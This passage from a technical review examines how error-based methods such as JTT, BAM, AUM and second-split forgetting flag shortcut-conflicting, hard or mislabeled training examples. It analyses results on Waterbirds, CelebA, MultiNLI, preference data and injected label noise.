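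Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to upweight exactly the shortcut-conflicting examples. Although this set contained no wrongly flagged examples, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%.

On CelebA, the reason is that Liu and colleagues' conflicting examples include the non-blond women, the largest group. If every conflicting face counted 50 times, as flagged faces do in JTT's settings for CelebA, blond women would make up only 0.6% of the weight on women, down from 24% of the women in the original data. Labeling every woman non-blond would then add little to the training loss. On Waterbirds, using the same weight for both minority groups gives more total weight to landbirds on water, which outnumber waterbirds on land by more than three to one.

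Group labels are much more useful when each group gets its own weight. Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% on Waterbirds by sampling all four groups equally often, and 89.1% by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. So retraining accuracy depends on how well the final weights balance the groups, and an impure flagged set can balance them better than a pure one.

Kumar also found that an impure flagged set can help. Rebalancing Waterbirds with the flags from his blur test raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, although most of the flagged images came from the majority groups. Accuracy on the majority groups fell by only one or two points. However, his ERM baseline was weak, and 80.8% is below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from ERM alone.

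### Fine-tuning on forgettable examples

Experiments on text usually measure success with a challenge set, a separate test set on which a known shortcut doesn't work. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used three of them:

- HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses most of the words of the first. In some pairs it follows from the first, and in others it doesn't, as when "the president advised the doctor" becomes "the doctor advised the president". Models trained on MultiNLI tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows.
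- PAWS has 677 pairs of questions that share many words but may or may not mean the same thing. It tests models trained on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora.
- FEVER-Symmetric tests models that decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Models trained on the original FEVER data can often guess the answer from the claim alone.

The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, before and after the second round of fine-tuning, which used forgettable examples from the weak model that ignores word order.

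| Training data | Flagged examples | Ordinary test accuracy | Challenge set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (392,703 pairs) | 63,390 (16%) | 84.4% → 83.1% | HANS: 62.9% → 70.5% |
| QQP (384,348 pairs) | 71,116 (19%) | 90.9% → 89.0% | PAWS: 34.5% → 48.8% |
| FEVER (242,911 pairs) | 76,368 (31%) | 86.1% → 87.1% | Symmetric, version 1: 57.7% → 61.0% |

Fine-tuning on 63,390 random pairs raised accuracy on HANS only to 63.6%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Stronger models also benefited. The large version of XLNet, another pretrained model, improved from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS and from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS. BERT's 14-point gain on PAWS is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing between the two answers would get about 50%.

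Results also depend on which model identifies the forgettable examples. BERT's own 17,748 forgettable examples raised accuracy on HANS to 68.9%, but an equally large sample of the weak model's forgettable examples did significantly better. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also trained BERT from its pretrained state on forgettable examples only. Trained on its own forgettable examples, BERT reached 49.6% on MultiNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% for a random set of the same size. Trained on the weak model's, it reached 68.2% on MultiNLI and 55.4% on HANS.

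Accuracy below 50% on HANS suggests that BERT had learned some relationship in reverse. Wrong labels could cause that, as could a training set consisting mostly of exceptions to useful cues. One would expect this pattern if a stronger identification model fails mainly on bad or very difficult examples, while a weaker one also fails on many ordinary pairs that need more than word matching.

In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) repeated the forgettable-example method with three pretrained models on three tasks: matching Chinese questions (LCQMC), judging entailment (SNLI) and classifying the sentiment of Chinese reviews (ChnSentiCorp). The table shows how many training examples each model forgot and how much the second round of fine-tuning changed its accuracy on a challenge set.

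| Task | BERT | ERNIE | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question matching: forgotten | 15,589 (6.5%) | 18,591 (7.8%) | 17,846 (7.5%) |
| Question matching: gain in points | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Entailment: forgotten | 55,696 (10.1%) | 51,397 (9.4%) | 37,466 (6.8%) |
| Entailment: gain in points | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Sentiment: forgotten | 1,154 (12.0%) | 1,161 (12.1%) | 1,187 (12.4%) |
| Sentiment: gain in points | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

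All nine cases show gains, but most are much smaller than those of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell in every case, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Du and colleagues suggest that the method works best for small models trained on large datasets, because such models forget more examples. The entailment results fit that explanation. The sentiment results fit it less well, since the three models forgot almost the same number of examples but had quite different gains.

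One paper compares the forgettable-example method with its own method, which doesn't use the training run to select examples. That method gives less weight to examples containing words that occur at least three times and appear with the same label at least 80% of the time. On question matching, it matched or beat the forgettable-example method on the challenge set for all three models, and ordinary accuracy rose instead of falling. So improving results on a challenge set doesn't require flagging examples by their training errors.

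### What a gain on a challenge set shows

A gain on HANS shows that a model has become less likely to predict entailment just because two sentences share many words, but not that the flagged pairs were correctly labeled exceptions to that shortcut.

One reason is that simply changing the threshold can produce much of the gain. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT could already distinguish entailment from non-entailment on HANS before the second round, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. After the second round, the best threshold was 0.5. Any training data that made the model less likely to predict entailment could have a similar effect, including mislabeled pairs such as true entailments labeled "contradiction".

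Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs is more informative, because these include all four combinations of label and word overlap:

| Group | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | right | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Entailment, low overlap | wrong | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Non-entailment, high overlap | wrong | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| Non-entailment, low overlap | right | 84.6% | 85.0% |

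Both entailment groups got worse and both non-entailment groups got better, which looks like a general shift away from predicting entailment. The worst group, entailment with low overlap, dropped by 2.6 points even though it conflicts with the shortcut, so the method reduced worst-group accuracy, the measure used for Waterbirds. The model also seems to have relied less on overlap, since the changes were larger for high-overlap pairs in both classes. Both effects raise HANS scores, and HANS has no low-overlap pairs, so it can't measure the drop in the worst group.

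Direct measurements of the flagged pairs are better evidence of group membership. In the full MultiNLI training set, the average word overlap (shared words as a fraction of all distinct words in the pair) is 0.33 for entailment and 0.22 for the other labels. Among the weak model's forgettable pairs, the order reverses, to 0.26 and 0.30. Normally, 31.5% of contradictions contain words such as "not" and "never", compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. The flagged set therefore contains a larger share of pairs whose recorded labels conflict with these shortcuts.

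However, wrong labels would shift the averages in the same direction. An entailment pair with a wrong label keeps its high overlap, so it would count as an exception. Among BERT's own forgettable pairs, the average overlap is 0.26 for every label, as it would be if the labels were completely random.

Fine-tuning on the weak model's forgettable examples did not improve results on several other tests, including a set of MultiNLI pairs that are hard to classify from the second sentence alone. Accuracy on that set rose from 76.5% to 78.0% when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used examples flagged by a model given only the second sentence, but they had to know which shortcut they were looking for to choose that model.

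### Tuning with and without group labels

JTT's results depend heavily on the group labels in the validation set. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy instead of accuracy on the worst group. Learning from Failure's worst-group accuracy fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker regularization and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network to memorize minority examples.

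Idrissi and colleagues also found that JTT depends on group labels for validation. Without them, its average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 19.7 points to 54.4%. ERM fell by 15.6 points but still did better than JTT, at 57.9%, and class reweighting reached 63.1%.

Tuning on validation groups limits what we can infer about the flags from JTT's success. Each combination of T, upweighting factor, learning rate and regularization produces a different model, and the one that does best on the minority validation examples is chosen. If wrong labels in the flagged set made a large upweighting factor harmful, the search would settle on a smaller factor or an earlier stopping point, or at worst on a factor of 1, which is ordinary ERM. High accuracy therefore means that at least one setting did more good than harm, which is possible even if the flagged set is badly contaminated.

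JTT's hyperparameter search doesn't need many group labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, though this dropped to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 images.

Some kinds of harm also don't show up in the validation groups. If the wrong labels in Waterbirds come from confusing species names, all photographs of an affected species probably have the same wrong label, including those used for validation and testing. A model that learned the error would then be scored as correct on those photographs.

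Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. Liu and colleagues' 97.3% for ERM on Waterbirds matches an average weighted by each group's share of the training data, in which the minority groups count for only 5%. With equal numbers of each bird on each background, the same model would average about 86%. If they used the training-weighted average for tuning, that would help explain why the minority groups had little influence on the settings chosen.

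Jo and colleagues tuned their method by mean accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set, without using its group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the standard version, which uses them. They caution that this result may depend on having a validation set that represents the test distribution. The Waterbirds validation and test sets both have balanced backgrounds, and someone who didn't know about the shortcut could hardly have balanced them on purpose.

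### Stopping by class difference

BAM stops training where the classes' validation accuracies are closest, which requires no group labels. For C classes, Li and colleagues average the difference over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Acc}_i - \mathrm{Acc}_j\right|$$

They applied the rule to both BAM and their own runs of JTT, with these worst-group accuracies:

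| Method and selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, validation groups | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT, class difference | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| BAM, validation groups | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, class difference | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |

Tuning with class difference instead of group labels lowers worst-group accuracy by at most 3.4 points, far less than the 24 and 40 points that JTT lost when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy. For BAM on Waterbirds, tuning with class difference on the full validation set worked better than tuning with worst-group accuracy on a tenth of it, which gave 88.4%. Li and colleagues ran 108 experiments on two artificial datasets with varying class and group sizes, and in every one a smaller class difference went with higher worst-group accuracy.

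Part of BAM's advantage over JTT comes from its second stage rather than from better flags. With its extra variables switched off, BAM still reached 87.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% to 90.2% with them on, depending on their strength. With identical error sets, continuing to train the same network in the second stage also worked better than starting a new one.

The results without group labels also depended partly on earlier work that used them. Li and colleagues took most of their settings, including the learning rate and regularization, from JTT, and Liu and colleagues had chosen those settings using group labels on the validation set. On Waterbirds, the class difference sometimes fluctuated wildly after the first 30 epochs, when the model was no longer learning anything useful, so Li and colleagues ignored any value that differed from the previous one by more than 10%. A user with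 a new dataset would have to find suitable settings and decide which fluctuations to ignore without knowing the worst-group accuracy.

The rule can also miss differences between groups when a classifier uses more than the background. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 73.3% of those on water, and 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 72.6% of those on land. With balanced backgrounds, its accuracy would be 86.3% on landbirds and 84.5% on waterbirds, a difference of less than 2 points, although the best and worst groups are almost 27 points apart. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study of shifts in group proportions, uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing. That would at least penalize a model that does equally badly on both classes, but it also averages over the groups within each class.

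This averaging is a particular problem when the minority is a small part of its class. Blond men make up about 6% of blond people in CelebA. If a model's accuracy on them fell from 80% to 60%, its accuracy on the blond class would drop by only about 1 point, and neither rule would be likely to detect the drop.

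## Mislabeled, ambiguous and hard examples in real datasets

Group labels and retraining results don't show how many flagged examples are mislabeled. The direct way to find out is to have people relabel some of them, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did for two text datasets, SNLI and WinoGrande. The task in SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two words fills a gap in a sentence.

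To choose a cutoff, they flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training data, retrained the model, and fitted a linear classifier to identify the flipped examples from their mean confidence alone. Because it has only one input, the classifier amounts to a confidence threshold. They then applied it to the original data and repeated the procedure for SNLI. Two members of the team relabeled a random sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels, and marked some as too ambiguous to decide.

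| Dataset | Examples flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 (3%) | 76% | 4% |
| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 (0.08%) | 67% | 13% |

In one mislabeled WinoGrande example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy. The question is which of them was careless, and the recorded answer is Amy.

About a quarter of the flagged SNLI examples and a third of the flagged WinoGrande examples were therefore clear, correctly labeled and just hard for the model. Some of these could be exceptions to a shortcut, but nobody checked. The published percentages also combine mislabeled examples with ambiguous ones, although someone training a model would want to treat the two differently.

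The samples were small. Swayamdipta and colleagues say they drew 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples from each dataset, but that can't be quite right for WinoGrande, where only 31 examples were flagged. The 4% figure for unflagged SNLI examples comes from about two sentence pairs, so the true share could easily be 1% or 10%.

Taken at face value, though, the figures imply that most of the bad examples are outside the flagged set. In SNLI, the flagged set would contain about 11,000 bad examples (76% of 15,000), and the rest of the data about 19,000 (4% of 485,000). In WinoGrande, the flagged set would contain only about 21 of the more than 5,000 bad examples. Very low confidence is good evidence that a label is bad, but we can't assume that the other labels are good.

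### Larger flagged sets look cleaner

The SNLI cutoff selected the least confident 3% of the data, whereas JTT's error sets contain 5% to 30%. A larger set should include more examples that are merely hard. Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large from its pretrained state on only a third of each dataset. The first number in each cell is accuracy on ordinary examples, and the second is accuracy on a separately built test set.

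| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Third with lowest confidence | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Third with highest variability | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

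The low-confidence third beat the random third in seven of the eight comparisons, which would hardly be possible if most of its labels were wrong. The SNLI figures are consistent with this, since even if all of the roughly 31,000 bad examples were in the low-confidence third, they would make up only 18% of it.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained BERT on only its own forgettable examples, which were 4.5% of MultiNLI. The model did far worse than when it was trained on a random set of the same size. The two experiments used different models and scores, but together they suggest that the share of bad labels is highest at the extreme end of the ranking and falls quickly as the cutoff becomes less strict.

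Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared their scores with human disagreement, using the SNLI development set, in which five people labeled each pair. People tended to disagree on pairs with low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about disagreement. Some pairs that people find ambiguous are therefore in the map's "hard-to-learn" region.

### Deleting examples with low margins

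The evidence that the area under the margin (AUM) finds mislabeled examples in unmodified data is mostly indirect. Pleiss and colleagues deleted the examples that their method marked as mislabeled and retrained. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they deleted 13% of the training data and test error fell by 1.2 percentage points. On WebVision50, a set of images from the web, they deleted 17% and error fell by 1.6 points. They also show some of the lowest-ranked images from MNIST and ImageNet, and describe some as clearly mislabeled and others as inherently ambiguous. Because these images are a selection, they don't show what fraction of the low-ranked examples are mislabeled.

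Lower test error suggests that the deleted images did more harm than good on average, but it doesn't show that 13% of CIFAR-100 is mislabeled. In an experiment with 20% added label noise on the same dataset, deleting the images flagged by AUM gave an error of 34.5%, slightly lower than the 35.5% from deleting exactly the images with added label errors. AUM probably removed some images whose original labels were wrong or unclear, though a network may also do better without some correctly labeled images.

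Average error is also a poor measure of performance on small groups. Deleting all 56 waterbirds on land from the training set would lower average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, by at most 1.2 points. Removing a few hundred bad labels elsewhere could easily offset that loss.

Low margins can also pick out entire classes. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained five networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of images. In CIFAR-100, the networks recognized 95% of motorcycles but only 51% of boys. The most likely reason is that boys look like members of several other classes, such as girls and men, a difficulty that would remain even if every label were right. Pukowski and Osmani use AUM to measure this kind of difficulty and add images to the hard classes,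 whereas another team used the same score to choose examples to delete. On CIFAR-100, adding generated images reduced the gap in recall between easy and hard classes from 16.5 to 13.8 points.

### Early errors on handwritten digits

In *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, Pukowski and Lu (2024) build the closest thing to a JTT error set on datasets without a planted shortcut. They track how widely each class is spread out inside the network during training. The spread first shrinks and then grows, and they collect the examples the network misclassifies at the turning point, so they don't have to choose a number of epochs. These examples make up about 7% of MNIST and 14% of FashionMNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters).

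On MNIST, networks trained only on these hard digits classified 50% to 61% of the easy test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the hard digits' labels can't be mostly random. Networks trained only on the easy digits classified 14% to 19% of the hard test digits correctly, and adding all the available hard digits to training raised this only to between 18% and 28%. This low accuracy could be because the hard digits are odd in different ways or because some are mislabeled, since in either case training on some hard digits would teach a network little about the others.

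### Forgetting on a second split

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, try to separate several kinds of difficult example with a second stage of training:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly, including those with wrong labels.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, and after every epoch check its predictions for the examples in A.

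The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the first epoch of step 3 from which the network never again predicts its recorded label:

$$\mathrm{SSFT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t} \neq y_i \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}$$

Its counterpart in step 2 is the learning time, the first epoch from which the network always predicts the recorded label. An example that the network forgets early is likely to be mislabeled.

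As with AUM, updates from similar, correctly labeled examples push the network away from a wrong label, and B contains many such examples. A rare but correctly labeled example has few similar examples in B, so nothing pushes against its label and the network forgets it slowly. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more parameters than examples. In their theorem, predictions on mislabeled examples flip first, those on rare examples flip only after very long training, and those on examples from complex groups, whose class signal is weaker, usually stay correct because B contains more of them.

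They tested the idea separately for each kind of difficulty. To create rare examples, they merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones of five subclasses each, with 32 to 500 images per subclass. Subclass size strongly affected learning time but hardly affected forgetting time. For complex examples, they mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and gave 10% of each wrong labels. The network learned many of the clean photographs as slowly as the mislabeled examples, but forgot those photographs much later.

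The next table shows how well each score finds mislabeled examples when 10% of the labels are randomly corrupted. The measure is AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Learning time | Share of epochs correct | Mean confidence | Forgetting events | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
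|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

In Maini and colleagues' own figures, the share of epochs in which the network is correct, a score from ordinary training, does better than second-split forgetting time on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on MNIST and EMNIST, although they describe second-split forgetting time as the best single score on every dataset. Forgetting events do worse than chance on three datasets, where mislabeled examples had fewer of them than correctly labeled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learns a wrong label so late that it has little time left to forget it,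 as with the meadowlark, which had a count of 0 after six epochs.

The evidence from data with no added noise is more modest. On the original CIFAR-10, deleting the examples that the network forgot earliest hurt test accuracy less than deleting random ones, while deleting those it learned last hurt more. So late-learned examples are, on average, more useful than random ones, which somewhat supports upweighting them. Maini and colleagues also list ten sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, that BERT forgot within three epochs. All ten have the wrong label, such as "negative" for a review that says a piece "works brilliantly". Maini and colleagues don't make clear whether those labels were wrong in the original dataset or were among the ones they changed.

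### Second-split forgetting and shortcuts

The theorem assumes that different groups have unrelated features, so a rare example shares nothing with the rest of B. Shortcut-conflicting examples violate this assumption, which causes the same problem as with AUM. A gull in a forest shares its background with about 1,750 landbirds in the other half of Waterbirds, so a network that relies mainly on backgrounds should forget the gull about as fast as a mislabeled landbird.

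Maini and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a network to tell horses from airplanes in CIFAR-10. The images it forgot earliest included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. They present this as a useful way to discover a shortcut, and it is if a person looks at the images. But someone who deleted the earliest forgotten examples as probable label errors would have deleted the minority groups. The method can distinguish mislabeled examples from rare ones in general, but it fails for the minority-group examples studied in this literature.

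It also requires a suitable learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very small, a large network learns B without forgetting anything from A. If it is very large, training can destroy what the network had learned. With a rate similar to the first stage's, forgetting times correlated at 0.81 across random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

Jo and colleagues argue that selecting examples by loss is fragile even when all labels are right, because the selection depends on the model and how it was trained. The correlation of only 0.52 for learning times supports their argument. Averages over epochs seem steadier, since the mean confidence and variability measures used by Swayamdipta and colleagues had correlations of at least 0.75 between seeds on WinoGrande.

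### Hard examples in preference data

Developers of language models face the same question about preference data, in which each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly split the data in half at random and trained models on each half. They measured the difficulty of each pair by its loss under models trained on the half that excluded that pair, averaged over three splits.

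Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest 40% or 50% of preference pairs improved all four models they tested, on both datasets. To check whether wrong labels were responsible, they sorted one dataset of about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40%. Training Mistral-7B on the swapped data did not remove the drop in performance caused by the hard pairs. They conclude that label noise isn't the main reason these pairs do harm.

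In this test, swapping the hardest pairs can improve the labels only if more than half of them were wrong. If 30% were mislabeled, swapping them all would correct that 30% and corrupt the other 70%. The result is good evidence that no more than half the labels are wrong, but the noise rate among these pairs could still be several times higher than in the rest of the data. The test also can't detect ambiguity, because swapping two equally good responses replaces one arbitrary label with another.

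A second experiment supports their view better. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the pairs from easiest to hardest and found where performance peaked. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the largest, with 14 billion, did best with the easiest 81%. The pairs between those points must contain something a larger model can use. However, the remaining 19% harmed even the largest model, and any wrong labels would probably be concentrated there.

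Both experiments used the cleaner of the two datasets. The drop was larger on the other, UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels. A trained reward model, rather than people, judged the results, so if it makes the same mistakes as the models being tested, a correctly labeled pair could count as harmful.

### Label errors in the robustness benchmarks

Some label errors in Waterbirds can be counted without looking at the photographs, because a bird's label is supposed to follow from its species. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) confirms that the wrong labels came from a search for parts of species names. With a corrected list, 2,483 of the 11,788 birds (21.1%) are waterbirds, compared with about 23% in the original.

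The 200 species have about 59 photographs each, so the three affected species account for about 177 wrong labels. That is 1.5% of all the images and 6.7% of those labeled "waterbird". The wrong labels outnumber the smallest group, which is 1.2% of the training set.

Few of the landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are in the minority group of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the birds labeled "waterbird" on water, presumably including about the same share of the mislabeled landbirds. Of the roughly 74 mislabeled landbirds in the training set, about 70 should be on water and only 4 among the 56 images labeled as waterbirds on land. Waterbirds is unusual because its creators chose the backgrounds based on the labels. In ordinary photographs, the background depends on the bird's real habitat, so most landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds would be on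 land and would count as minority examples.

The species labels can also be wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that the team that labeled NABirds, another bird dataset, found an error rate of about 4% in CUB, the source of the bird photographs. Most of these errors shouldn't matter here, since a gull mislabeled as another kind of gull still gets the label "waterbird". Even if every error changed the label, they would affect about 190 training images.

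Wrong labels also make high scores on Waterbirds harder to interpret. If the test set has the same share of errors from species names, about 43 of its 642 waterbirds on land are really landbirds. A classifier that applied the stated rule perfectly would then score 93% on that group. Several methods report worst-group accuracies of 91% or 92%, so their classifiers either apply the rule almost perfectly or have learned to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds.

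CelebA is more exposed to label errors because its labels describe ordinary photographs. Its training set has about 66,900 men recorded as not blond and 1,387 recorded as blond, the smallest group. If annotators had wrongly marked about 1% of the non-blond men as blond, those roughly 670 faces would make up almost half of the smallest group. This error rate is hypothetical, but it seems plausible because people could reasonably disagree about whether light brown hair is blond.

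MultiNLI has a similar problem. About 11,000 of its training pairs are contradictions with a negation, while the smallest group, entailment with a negation, has 1,521 pairs. The SNLI figures above imply that about 6% of SNLI pairs are mislabeled or ambiguous. If MultiNLI had the same rate, and annotators split the affected contradictions evenly between entailment and neutral, about 330 pairs in the smallest group, more than a fifth of it, would really be contradictions or disputable.

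Automatic detectors may not help with such errors. A detector can recognize a wrong label if many similar examples have a different label. But George and colleagues expect detectors to fail without further assumptions when examples are few and their labels conflict, as in small minority groups.

The benchmark covers text and tabular data, with both uniform random label noise and noise from hand-written labeling rules, which repeat the same mistake. The Waterbirds script is one such rule and gives every Western Meadowlark the same wrong label. A network can therefore learn that the species is a waterbird, and a detector that looks for conflicts between similar examples could miss all of these errors. A detector's success on random errors is weak evidence that it would find the errors in Waterbirds.

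### Bounds for the error set of JTT

None of these studies had people relabel the error set of a method like JTT on an unmodified benchmark, but the known errors in Waterbirds allow a rough estimate. Of the 257 images in Liu and colleagues' error set, 118 belong to minority groups by their recorded labels. If the set contains all 4 of the mislabeled landbirds on land, purity is 44% instead of 46%. If, in the worst case, every species error also changes the label, the expected number of mislabeled minority images rises to about 13 and purity falls to 41%. In Waterbirds, wrong labels among the minority images are thus a much smaller problem than the many flagged images from the majority groups.

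Those majority images may include far more wrong labels. The identification model classified 62.5% of the landbirds on water as landbirds. At the same rate, about 44 of the 70 or so landbirds on water that are mislabeled "waterbird" would be in the error set, making up a third of its 136 images labeled as waterbirds on water. Together with the 4 mislabeled birds on land, they would make up 19% of the whole set. That share would be 29% if the model classified all of the mislabeled landbirds on water as landbirds, and could be close to zero if it had learned to classify the affected species as waterbirds.

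Upweighting mislabeled images, such as a photo of a meadowlark on a lake with the label "waterbird", would encourage a model to rely on the background. Liu and colleagues replaced the flagged images (the error set) with random ones from the same groups, which should have removed most of the wrong labels, but worst-group accuracy didn't improve. Either the error set contained few mislabeled images or they did little measurable harm.

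For CelebA and MultiNLI, the calculation can't go this far without a measured error rate. The JTT error set contains about 95% of the CelebA faces labeled as blond men, so it must also contain most of the mislabeled faces in that group, unless those are unusually likely to be among the missing 5%. If 1% of dark-haired men were mislabeled as blond, at least 595 of the roughly 1,300 "blond men" in the error set would have dark hair, and each would count 50 times in the second training run.

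## Experiments with injected label noise

The true label error rates of CelebA and MultiNLI are unknown, so many researchers corrupt a chosen share of the training labels at random, train as usual and measure how much accuracy drops.

The stated noise rate can mean two things. Some teams always change a selected label to a different class, while others draw the new label from all the classes, including the right one. With the second procedure, "10% noise" makes 9% of the labels wrong with ten classes and 5% with two.

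### Overlapping scores

Ahn and Yun (2022) used the second procedure in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*. They ran the official code for JTT, Learning from Failure and Disen (a later method with the same weighting formula as Learning from Failure) with the published settings, changing only the labels. They tested JTT on Waterbirds and the other two on Colored MNIST. As the noise rate rose, all three methods came to perform worse than ordinary training.

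In all three methods, correctly labeled examples that conflict with the shortcut scored about the same as mislabeled examples that are consistent with it, so no cutoff could separate them. The idealized background-only model has this problem by construction, and Ahn and Yun found it in trained networks. When they scored examples by entropy, which does not depend on the recorded label, the scores separated conflicting examples from consistent ones, whether or not the labels were correct.

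In a second set of experiments, Ahn and Yun retuned each method on a held-out tenth of the corrupted training data, with 30 trials per method. One dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, has ten classes of small photographs. Most images in a class share one kind of distortion, such as snow or fog, which is the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test sets where the shortcut doesn't predict the class. EIIL is a method that infers group labels.

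| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 29.9% | 58.0% | 24.5% | 29.7% |
| JTT | 63.2% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| Disen | 31.5% | 69.2% | 22.5% | 28.4% |
| EIIL | 24.5% | 42.3% | 20.3% | 22.7% |

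On Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary training beat all four methods, though at 10% noise its lead over Learning from Failure was within the variation between runs. On Colored MNIST, JTT beat ordinary training by 24 points in the first setting and 7 in the second, so an error-based method can still help when some labels are wrong.

The table has no noise-free results, so we can't tell from it how much of each deficit the noise caused. The noise rate also matters less than one might expect. ERM did far better on Colored MNIST with 50% noise than with 10%, presumably because the training set had five times as many conflicting images.

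### Why JTT gained on Colored MNIST

JTT's gain is surprising because its error set should have consisted mostly of mislabeled images. If the identification model had learned only the colors, it would have flagged consistent images with wrong labels (8.9% of the data) and conflicting images with correct labels (0.9%). Only the conflicting images, about one in eleven of those flagged, would have been useful.

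The number of classes probably made the difference. In Waterbirds, every mislabeled landbird has the label "waterbird", so upweighting the errors adds weight to a single wrong answer. In Colored MNIST, the wrong labels on images of a 3 are spread over nine other digits. With C classes and symmetric noise at an actual rate n, a particular wrong label outweighs the right one for consistent examples only if

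$$\lambda_{\text{up}} > \frac{(C-1)(1-n)}{n}$$

This threshold is 91 for ten classes and 9% wrong labels. For Waterbirds with 5% wrong labels it is 19, well below the upweighting factor of 100 in JTT's published settings.

Upweighting also changes how well each feature predicts the recorded label. The next table shows the calculation for Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, 9% wrong labels and an identification model that uses only color.

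| Upweighting factor | Share of weight where color matches the recorded label | Share of weight where the digit matches the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 15.4% | 23.2% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 16.8% |

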